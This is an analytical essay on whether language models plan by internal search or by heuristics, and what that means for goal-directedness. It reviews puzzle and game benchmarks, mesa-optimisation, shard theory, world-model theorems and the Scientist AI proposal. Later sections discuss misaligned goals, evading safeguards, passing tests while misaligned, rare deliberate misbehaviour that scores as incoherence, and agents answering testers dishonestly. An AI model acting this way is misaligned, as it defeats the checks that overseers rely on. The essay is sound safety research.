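h(s) is a heuristic score for position s, based on features such as unblocked lines of two or three pieces. "Best" means the highest value on the model's turn and the lowest on the opponent's. At the end of a branch, V equals h. If γ is 1, the model relies on the scores at the ends of its branches, as a full search would. If γ is 0, it scores the board right after its own move and ignores everything later.

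Suppose move A scores 5, but the opponent has a reply that lowers it to −10. Move B scores 3, and the opponent's best reply lowers it to 2. A player with γ = 1 takes the replies into account and picks B, while a player with γ = 0 ignores them and picks A. The estimated γ was near zero for all 13 models with enough data. With a different set of features, it was zero for 10 of them and between 0.21 and 0.44 for the other three.

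Chen and colleagues then deleted parts of the reasoning of three models and made them choose again immediately.

| Text deleted | Moves that changed, by model |
|---|---|
| The final decision | 0.0% to 2.1% |
| Also all analysis of the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| Also all analysis of the longest rejected line | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Analysis of the chosen move, except paragraphs that mention only that move | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
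| The same, but with paragraphs about the opponent's replies also kept | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |

The reasoning text drives the choice, but the deeper lines in it add almost nothing. Leela's chess network, by contrast, uses a later move that it never writes down.

The deletions are weaker evidence against deep search than they appear. A paragraph that mentions only the chosen move may be a verdict, such as "this looks strongest", that the model reached by analysing the replies. Deleting that analysis afterwards can't show whether the model used it to reach the verdict. The fitted formula doesn't depend on these deletions, though, and gives the same result.

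Even so, these models do search by the working definition. They generate several first moves, score them and choose one. They search only one move deep and rely on heuristics beyond that. For example, a model can recognize the threat of a loss on the next move from an open line of three enemy pieces, without imagining that move. Chen and colleagues suggest that ignoring deeper lines may even be sensible if the model's picture of the board gets less reliable with each imagined move. They tested only one game, and none of the models they tested is from 2026.

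### Sliding tiles

In the 8-puzzle, a player puts eight numbered tiles in order on a 3×3 grid by sliding them one at a time into the empty square. There are 181,440 solvable positions, and none needs more than 31 moves, so an ordinary search program can solve any of them. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) tested four models on 50 random positions without letting them run code. The table shows each model's best result across three styles of prompt.

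| Model | First attempt | With feedback and up to three more attempts | Choosing one move at a time from a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 30% | 68% | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 8% | 18% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2% | 18% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5-Thinking did best when the prompt included worked examples of a search guided by each tile's distance from its correct place. To reach its 68% success rate, it also needed a hint giving the length of the shortest solution. Its successful attempts took an average of 24 minutes, 75,000 tokens and 49 moves, when 21 moves would have been enough.

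The last column is the most surprising, because the list contained only legal moves and so removed the most common kind of error. Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the models plan badly even when they don't have to keep track of the board. But this test also took away most of the model's written memory, because the researchers prompted it again after every move and gave it only the current position, the legal moves and its previous move. A search needs a record of the positions it has visited, especially in this puzzle, where the player often has to move a tile away from its place to let another through. Without a record, a rule that always moves tiles closer to their places can go back and forth forever. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every run, which ended the attempt.

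### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), the Apple study that reported a "complete accuracy collapse", tested models on four puzzles whose size could be increased step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there.

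Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without written reasoning, and DeepSeek R1 with the similar DeepSeek V3, which doesn't reason at length. Reasoning didn't help on easy puzzles but helped a lot on medium ones. On hard puzzles, all the models scored near zero, and the reasoning models wrote less as the puzzles approached that difficulty. Giving the reasoning models the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi made no difference.

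*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that Lawsen says Claude Opus mostly wrote, made two main objections. The first was that long answers run into output limits, and that models' outputs acknowledge this. One output read, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." The second was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so the study had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles.

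The second objection was right, and Apple's revised paper leaves out those cases. It adds that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, where the solution takes 11 moves. The first objection explains much less. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 disks, but the models failed at around 8, as Lawsen acknowledges. With 8 disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255, and stopping early to save space would not explain an illegal move.

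Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, and they nearly always got it right, though he ran too few trials to be sure. This shows that they know the method, which is in many textbooks, but not that they can carry it out or that they can search.

The Tower of Hanoi hardly tests search, because a simple rule gives the right move every time. It tests whether a model can follow a rule without a slip. Even if the error rate per move stays the same, accuracy collapses as disks are added. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time solves the puzzle in 73% of attempts with 5 disks, 8% with 8 disks, and about 1 in 30,000 with 10 disks. Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* treated this collapse as a reason to doubt that such models could lead to general intelligence, while conceding that many people also go wrong with 8 disks. On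 the Alignment Forum, *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* warned against overlooking such mundane explanations.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, so the length of the answer was not a constraint, but the model still began to fail at around 8 disks. On River Crossing, it reliably solved cases with up to 100 pairs when the boat held four. It struggled with four and five pairs when the boat held three, and it wrote the most on those cases.

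River Crossing is the better test of search, and these results fit a model that relies on recipes where it can. With a boat for four, two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back. Nobody is separated from their agent, and repeating this moves 100 pairs in 197 crossings. With a boat for three, two pairs don't fit, so the solver has to search for another method. Gemini seems to have searched, since it wrote so much, but it often failed.

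Later models do better on some of these puzzles. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), GPT-5-mini solved 73% of Tower of Hanoi problems of various sizes without help. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) still reports limits that depend on complexity in models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. These tests predate GPT-6 Astra, which solves most Tower of London puzzles, which are similar to Tower of Hanoi, even without writing any reasoning. The 2025 scores are therefore a poor guide to the best current models' abilities.

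### The same model with and without reasoning

*From Pixels to BFS* (2026) measured how much written reasoning helps models solve mazes by switching it off and keeping everything else the same. GPT-5.5 solved 15% of the mazes with no reasoning, 92% with low reasoning effort and 96% with medium effort. GPT-5.4 went from 12% to 85%. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed at 4%, perhaps because it misread the mazes and used the extra reasoning to search the wrong ones.

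Backtracking helps a solver a lot in mazes because they have dead ends, but long mazes also take many steps. Testing on mazes of the same length with no junctions would show how much of the gain from written reasoning comes from search.

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, reports GPT-6 Astra's scores at six levels of reasoning effort in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The benchmark consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. In the standard setup, Astra can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. In a second setup, OpenAI's software also preserves the model's reasoning between turns, in a form outsiders can't read, and condenses long histories.

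| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Earlier reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

When Astra had only its notes, maximum reasoning effort nearly doubled the score, but low effort did worse than none. Even with effort set to "none", Astra still kept notes, which included object positions, rules and plans several moves long. Preserving earlier work helped far more than extra reasoning, and once the software preserved it, the level of effort hardly mattered. This fits the 8-puzzle result, where GPT-5-Thinking failed every time it had to start afresh after each move. Written search lets a model try again when a heuristic is wrong, but the second attempt is only better than the first if the model can still see what it has already ruled out.

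When Astra could also run code, it often did the search entirely in code instead of in its reasoning text. For one maze-like game with guards and patrols, it wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict the patrols. Astra used its learned heuristics to decide what to program and left the searching to an ordinary algorithm.

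## Whether relying on heuristics makes a model less goal-directed

Goal-directedness here means the degree to which a system's behaviour is well explained by the pursuit of some outcome, including when circumstances change. The route-finding programs that GPT-6 Astra wrote searched but had no goals of their own, so one part of a system can search while another pursues the goal. This complicates the common view that a model made of heuristics can pursue goals only weakly.

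### Searching, representing a goal and pursuing an outcome

People who argue about goals in AI often conflate searching internally, representing a goal explicitly, and acting to bring about an outcome. A system can do some of these without the others.

A SAT solver searches, and it represents an objective because it stores the list of conditions to satisfy. But it doesn't pursue anything in the world. If the computer runs out of memory, the solver crashes rather than closing other programs to free memory.

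Female digger wasps stock their burrows with paralysed crickets for their young. The naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre watched a wasp leave her cricket at the entrance while she checked inside. Each time he moved the cricket away, she dragged it back and checked again, about 40 times in all. Other wasps he tested soon took the cricket straight in. The first wasp kept overcoming an obstacle to stocking her burrow, but apparently by running a fixed routine, without comparing alternatives.

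A thermostat represents a target temperature and brings the room to it without any search. A language model that summarises a novel about a bank robbery has to represent the robbers' goal, but it doesn't pursue that goal.

| System | Searches | Represents a goal | Brings an outcome about |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solver | Yes | Yes, the conditions | No |
| Model summarising the novel | Not necessarily | Yes, the robbers' | No |
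| Thermostat | No | Yes, the set temperature | Yes |
| Digger wasp | Apparently not | Apparently not | Yes, in familiar conditions |
| Taxi model trained on random walks | No sign of it | Yes, the destination | Mostly |

Systems that search without representing any goal are harder to find, because a search has to score its candidates somehow. But the score can be only indirectly related to the outcome. The language models that played four-in-a-row mostly scored moves by features such as unblocked lines, not by whether the move led to a win.

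### The case that heuristics weaken goals

The best-known argument for caring about internal search comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. By this definition, humans are optimisers because their brains search for ways to get what they want. Most plants aren't, because they carry out heuristics that evolution selected in advance. A bottle cap isn't either, because it was a person who searched for a design that would keep water in the bottle.

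The difference between heuristics and optimisation matters most in new situations. A heuristic is useful because it worked in the past, and it may fail when conditions change. An optimiser computes its action from its objective, so it should keep moving towards that objective in unfamiliar conditions. This is how humans came to build computers, which evolution never selected them to do, and how they can act against what evolution selected for, such as by deciding not to have children.

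Hubinger and colleagues worry that training could give a network of this kind the wrong objective. They call the objective a network learns its mesa-objective, to distinguish it from the objective used in training. Suppose that developers train an agent to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. The agent could score perfectly in training by learning to look for either doors or red things. If it learned to look for red things, then in a maze with blue doors and other red objects it would skilfully navigate to the wrong object.

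If this argument is right, a bag of heuristics should be less dangerous than an optimiser, because it would become ineffective instead of competently pursuing the wrong goal. But the example doesn't depend on search. An agent with good rules for getting through mazes and a rule for moving towards anything red would fail in the same way. Hubinger and colleagues concede in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives, and say they assume it provides enough structure for such objectives.

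Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, gives another reason to expect weak or divided goals. They described human values as a collection of "shards", learned influences on decisions that become active only in certain contexts. Someone might be drawn to chocolate in a shop but not think of it at work. A language model trained on many tasks might similarly learn separate influences that favour passing tests, giving short answers and doing what the user asks. These agree on most tasks, but when they conflict, the choice depends on which influences the situation activates most strongly, much as Leela's cautious heuristics can outweigh its look-ahead.

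A model that fits shard theory would have many small goals instead of one large one. It might behave consistently within each familiar context but not across contexts. Shard theory doesn't rule out planning, since a shard could influence which plans a person considers and chooses. The theory conflicts more with the idea of a single objective than with search.

### Whether models fail consistently

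Influences that pull in different directions might make a model's mistakes inconsistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested how consistently models fail. They reasoned that a model pursuing the wrong goal should make the same kind of error each time, while a model that pursues no stable goal should make scattered errors. They ran each question at least 30 times in most experiments and split the error into two parts:

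error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Error-incoherence is variance's share of the total error. It is 0 when every error is the same and 1 when the errors cancel out on average.

The table gives invented examples for a question with four options, using squared error. Each answer counts as 1 for the option chosen and 0 for the others.

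| Answers over many runs | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong option | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Right 40% of the time, otherwise spread evenly over the wrong options | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.6 |
| Right 90% of the time, otherwise always the same wrong option | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real software repairs, and questions about AI safety. For their main multiple-choice results, they used a formula based on the probabilities a model assigns to the options, but they report that squared error gave a similar pattern.

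On every task, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Longer questions are usually harder, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. Runs with more reasoning than the median were substantially more incoherent than shorter ones, though both were about equally accurate. On open-ended safety questions, which had no right answer to measure bias against, answers also varied more when the models reasoned for longer. In one example, Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time it was asked about being disconnected.

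Model size had mixed effects. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the researchers call the second trend noisy. They also trained small transformers to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the right goal faster than they learned to pursue it consistently.

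Hägele and colleagues drew 320 answers to each science question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias stayed the same. An agent acting in the real world often can't average over several attempts, because some actions, such as deleting a file, can't be undone. The researchers therefore expect failures of very capable AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

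This is good evidence that the models' errors became more scattered on long tasks, but weak evidence about whether models have goals. A chess player who wants to win can still lose in a different way each time. Similarly, the larger networks in the imitation experiment had mostly learned the right objective and still made scattered errors.

The measure also does not separate heuristics from search. A heuristic that responds to the same misleading cue every time gives the same wrong answer every time, which counts as bias. A search that picks its candidates at random can reach a different answer on each run, which counts as variance.

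The third row of the table shows a more serious problem for safety. A model that misbehaves in one run out of ten, always towards the same end, scores 0.9 and looks highly incoherent, so a high score doesn't rule out rare, deliberate misbehaviour. With single answers and squared error, the score automatically rises as errors become rarer. This effect can't explain why harder questions had more incoherent errors, because models make more errors on them, which should lower the score.

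Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. Of all the ways a system could change from one state to the next, only a vanishingly small share consistently optimise a fixed objective. The same is true of systems that play good chess, yet training finds those. The argument shows that developers shouldn't expect a coherent optimiser to arise by accident, but reinforcement learning deliberately rewards models for reaching outcomes. The researchers themselves point out that if developers train for the wrong objective, that error would come to dominate as models become more capable.

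### The case that heuristics can support strong goals

*Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (Nate Soares, posting as So8res, 2023) defines wanting purely by behaviour. A system wants an outcome if it causes that outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. People don't think a blender wants to blend apples, but they might start to talk about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, even if they knew nothing about how it worked inside.

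Soares argued that a system can't become good at long, difficult projects without coming to want things in this sense. Such projects require steering a complicated world into a particular state while things go wrong, so being good at them is nearly the same thing as getting past obstacles. He called the point almost a tautology. If he is right, a model that always gets past the obstacles using heuristics wants the outcome as much as one that searches.

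The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied on the Alignment Forum that he thought Soares overstated the connection, though he agreed that more powerful systems are more likely to want things in this sense. One of Soares's examples of a task beyond the AI of the time was writing a long series of books with a lot of foreshadowing. Christiano pointed out that a writer, human or AI, can decide what will happen and then include hints about it. A system could do both without any goal that extends beyond the books.

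Another commenter asked what happens if someone prompts a language model for a way to reach some outcome despite the obstacles so far, then connects the answer to machinery that carries it out. The combined system would want the outcome in Soares's sense, but the model would just be answering questions. The danger remains, because the combined system still gets past the obstacles. But the goal may come from the request and the surrounding software, so researchers who look for it only in the model's weights may miss it.

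Even if wanting is a matter of behaviour, strong wanting might require a certain structure. *Agent structure problem* describes the conjecture that a system that behaves like an agent probably has the structure of one. Scott Garrabrant wrote a post about the idea in 2019, and John Wentworth later offered a bounty for progress on it. A giant lookup table could behave like an agent without having that structure, so Garrabrant proposed a weaker version, in which the agent-like structure may be in the system, in the process that produced it, or in whatever picked it out for attention. Block's conversation machine fits this version because its programmers worked out every sensible reply in advance.

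The weaker version is more plausible but of little use for language models. Training is a search for weights that score well, so every trained model has an optimiser in its history. The weaker version would therefore hold even for a model that used only heuristics, just as it would for a wasp if evolution counts as an optimiser. Only the original version implies that there is a search inside the network.

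In a 2022 post, Wentworth gave a reason to expect general-purpose search, a procedure that takes a goal as input and returns a plan, and can therefore serve many goals. He argued that heuristics for narrowing a search tend to depend on the environment but not on the goal. On a road map, for example, straight-line distance is a useful guide whatever the destination. Most big tasks also break down into smaller goals, so a system that can solve for any goal can reuse the same machinery.

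The taxi model trained on random walks covers 4,516 intersections, which make about 20 million pairs of start and destination. It learned one map that serves every destination rather than a separate route for each pair, which would be wasteful, but it showed no sign of comparing routes. Pressure to reuse the same parts of a network therefore favours general methods that take a goal as input, and search is only one of these.

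### What a competent agent must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is competent at enough goals that take several steps, its choices must contain a predictive model of its environment. Such an agent can't do without this model by learning good reactions to each situation instead.

Their environment has a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks an action, and the next state follows with some probability. In this paper, a world model is an estimate of all those probabilities. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach state 4, then reach state 9", or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent receives a goal and must achieve it at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would.

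Suppose the agent can repeatedly push a door that opens with an unknown probability. For every k from 0 to 99, a tester offers it a bet on 100 pushes. Stepping left first wins if the door opens at most k times, and stepping right first wins if it opens more than k times. If the door opens 30% of the time, a perfect agent steps right for every k up to 29 and left from 30 onwards. The tester can estimate the probability from where the agent switches, having seen only its first step in each bet. An imperfect agent may switch at a slightly different point, which makes the estimate less exact.

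Doing this for every state and action recovers the whole model. If P is a true probability and P̂ is the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.3 and goals up to 101 sub-goals deep, the estimate is within 0.07 for an agent that does 90% as well as the best one, and within 0.09 for one that does only 50% as well. An agent's behavior on long goals can therefore reveal an accurate model even if the agent often fails. Rare events are an exception. For P = 0.001, the estimate for the 90% agent could be off by almost five times P, so that agent need not have learned how likely such an event is.

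The theorem assumes that the environment follows fixed rules, and that the agent can get from any state to any other and sees the environment's state in full. It also assumes that the agent chooses without randomness and is competent at every goal in a set. Richens and colleagues tested how much the last assumption matters in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agents violated it by failing completely on some goals at every depth, but the recovered model still had a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

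*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the assumptions that the agent acts deterministically and sees its whole environment. Agents that choose partly at random must also contain a world model as long as δ is below one half, though the guarantee for them is weaker. The paper also extends the result to agents that are competent at a much smaller set of goals.

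Richens and colleagues also proved that some agents need no model. If an agent only has to reach its goal on the next step, one can't recover anything about the probabilities from its choices. If a language model were competent only at tasks like this, the theorem would not apply to it.

The authors make clear that they proved that the agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. A lookup table that listed the best action for every goal and history would also satisfy the theorem, since a tester could offer it the same bets. The agent "contains" a model only in the weak sense that someone could work out the model from its choices. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that even a policy, a rule for choosing actions, can count as implicitly containing a model of the world.

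The theorem therefore leaves open whether these models search at runtime, but it undermines one argument that relying on heuristics means having weak goals. Heuristics that work for many multi-step goals must together capture how the environment behaves, so they can't be a set of unrelated habits. The taxi models are consistent with this, since only the one with a usable map handled most detours.

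The theorem also concerns agents that receive a goal from outside. An agent that can pursue any goal it receives may not have a lasting goal of its own, so this competence doesn't show which goal, if any, a model has.

### Measuring goal-directedness from behaviour

Hubinger and colleagues point out that any system can be described as pursuing some objective. A bottle cap, for example, perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. A useful measure of goal-directedness has to exclude such empty objectives and give higher scores to behaviour that is unlikely to be an accident.

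MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, do this by asking how well a goal predicts a system's choices. In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which holds cheese, and smells which way the cheese is. They build a family of imaginary mice that want the cheese and are competent to different degrees, but otherwise behave as randomly as possible. They then find the one that best predicts the real mouse and compare it with random guessing:

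goal-directedness = average of ln(probability it gave to the real choice) − ln(1 ÷ number of options)

If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best predictor gives that direction a probability of 0.8. Its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because both behaviours are equally unlikely to be accidental. A mouse that moves at random scores 0.

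MacDermott and colleagues proved that, on their measure of goal-directedness, a system scores zero for any goal it can't influence. In a small grid world with a cliff and wind, scores fell as they made an agent's choices more random. Scores also fell when they enlarged the target area, since reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it.

The formula does not refer to search. A mouse that follows its nose by a fixed rule scores the same as one that plans a route, if they make the same choices. This fits the behavioural view, but the measure uses only the situations that the system meets, so it can't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that follows a smell that usually comes from cheese. The researchers suggest that looking inside a network might eventually reveal which goal it would still pursue if circumstances changed.

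The score also depends on which outcomes the tester chooses. A system can score highly for goals about its own actions just by being predictable, so we would learn little from measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. If a model steers towards an outcome that nobody thought to measure, its score will be misleadingly low. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) takes a similar approach, comparing how likely a set of choices is under a method that generates goal-directed behaviour and under one that generates less of it.

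A weak model may fail at a task despite trying as hard as it can. To separate effort from ability, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare a model's result with what it could have achieved by fully using its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of abilities − random result)

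In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block was between 5 and 10 cm tall, and each measurement was off by about 10%, so the model did better if it measured a block several times. The researchers estimated the model's measuring ability by asking it to do nothing except measure a block. A tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm. If a model's measuring ability would let it build towers averaging 18 cm, but its towers averaged 17 cm, it would score 2/3, because it gained 2 of the possible 3 cm.

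They tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, on this task and three others. Most models didn't fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. All the models took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each, but went ahead without doing so.

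Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across the four tasks, which suggests the score reflects something stable about each model. Everitt and colleagues also found that a capable model isn't necessarily goal-directed. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified tower when that was the whole task, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan the tower.

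A collection of context-bound heuristics would produce this pattern. A request to measure a block would activate careful measuring, while a request to build a tower would activate building. But the models may instead have been pursuing a competing goal from training, such as finishing quickly, and the researchers say they measured only goals they gave in the prompt. They also left out reasoning models because these often invented the environment's replies, so the scores may not describe current systems.

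Researchers have since begun to combine both kinds of evidence. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that a language model agent was robust to changes that left a task equally hard, and to having to reach an intermediate goal first. This suggests something more general than memorised responses. But goal-like cues unrelated to the task still affected the agent, which looks like a heuristic responding to the wrong thing. The researchers also probed the agent's hidden states for information relevant to the goal before and after it reasoned, though a probe alone can't show that the agent used that information.

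### Which kind of system is safer

Goal-directedness is both useful and dangerous. Everitt and colleagues note that many ethical principles call for only partial goal-directedness; for example, it is good to make money but not by fraud. Developers therefore want a system that pursues the right goals within limits, and they need to be able to check and correct it. The difficulties differ between systems that search and systems that rely on heuristics.

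Wentworth argued in a 2022 post on "Retarget the Search" that an explicit search could make a model easier to correct. If a network contains a general-purpose search that takes a goal as input, researchers could find where it stores the goal and replace it with another. They wouldn't have to specify the new goal from scratch if the network already had an internal concept for it, such as what its user intends. The search's full capability would then be directed at the new goal.

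Changing a model's goal by editing its search would require the network to have a single search and to store the goal separately. Researchers would have to find both, recognise the right concept, and make sure that nothing else in the network overrides the result. They have done small versions of the edit on Claude by swapping a planned rhyme or a country, but these edits changed a word or a fact, not a lasting objective. In Qwen-3, planning for "a" or "an" used different mechanisms from rhyming, which makes a single search module less likely.

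If the search has the wrong goal and researchers don't notice, the consequences are worse than with unreliable heuristics. A system that searches can get round obstacles, including safeguards, in ways its developers never foresaw. It may also pass every test, as the agent that looked for red things did while all the doors were red.

If a model's behaviour comes from thousands of context-dependent heuristics, its goal isn't stored in any one place where researchers could edit it, and a list of all the heuristics might not reveal how they combine in a new situation. Testing is also less informative, because good behaviour in one context is weak evidence of good behaviour in another. The failures may be scattered and unpredictable, as Hägele and colleagues expect. Developers can catch some of them by running a task several times or adding independent checks, but an agent has to get an irreversible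 action right the first time.

One advantage of scattered failures is that a system making random mistakes doesn't try to get past the next check, as a system pursuing a bad outcome in Soares's sense would. This advantage disappears if the system's heuristics are good enough for it to pursue the outcome reliably. The most worrying case may be a model that steers robustly towards some outcome but has no explicit goal that an inspector could read.

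The theorem on world models offers some help with either kind of system. Richens and colleagues suggest that developers could extract an agent's world model from its choices, without access to its weights, and use it to check whether a plan is safe. The extracted model should become more accurate as the agent becomes more capable. So far they have extracted world models only in very small artificial environments, and a real agent might not answer the tester's questions honestly.

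### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a system that would search for explanations without pursuing outcomes. One part would generate theories that could explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and assign probabilities to the answers. If asked why a bridge collapsed, it might give a 70% probability to metal fatigue and 20% to a design error. This would count as search under the working definition because the system would generate and weigh candidates, but it would be looking for an accurate account of the world rather than a way to change it.

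The designers have to prevent a system like this from acquiring goals. If training rewarded it for the effects of its answers, it could learn to give answers that change the world. For example, predicting that a bank will fail can cause it to fail, which makes the prediction correct. The designers propose a training objective that doesn't depend on the system's interactions with the real world. They also propose asking it only counterfactual questions, such as what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer, so that it can't choose an answer for its effect on the outcome.

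They foresee three main uses: speeding up scientific research, checking the actions of AI agents for danger, and helping people build more powerful AI safely. The theorem on world models doesn't rule out this plan, because it shows that competent agents must have a world model, not that a system with a world model must be an agent.

However, people could easily turn a question-answering system like Scientist AI into an agent. A user could ask which action is most likely to lead to some outcome, carry out that action, report the result and ask again. A short program could do this automatically, and the loop would pursue the outcome even if the system itself had no goals. Using Scientist AI to check actions, as its designers suggest, would help only if whoever runs the loop accepts its warnings.

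Soares raised a deeper objection in 2023, which applies to any system that only answers questions. He expected that an AI that could answer sufficiently hard and varied questions would probably have goals, and that answering questions was unlikely to be its main one. Working out a difficult theory can involve deciding which ideas to pursue, which calculations to run and what to do when an approach fails, and a system that learns to do this well learns to get past obstacles. Bengio and colleagues could answer that these obstacles lie within a calculation, as they do for a SAT solver, and that a fixed training objective gives the system no reason to look beyond that calculation. They describe their measures as reducing the risk of agency emerging, and nobody has yet shown that they would work in a system much more capable than today's.
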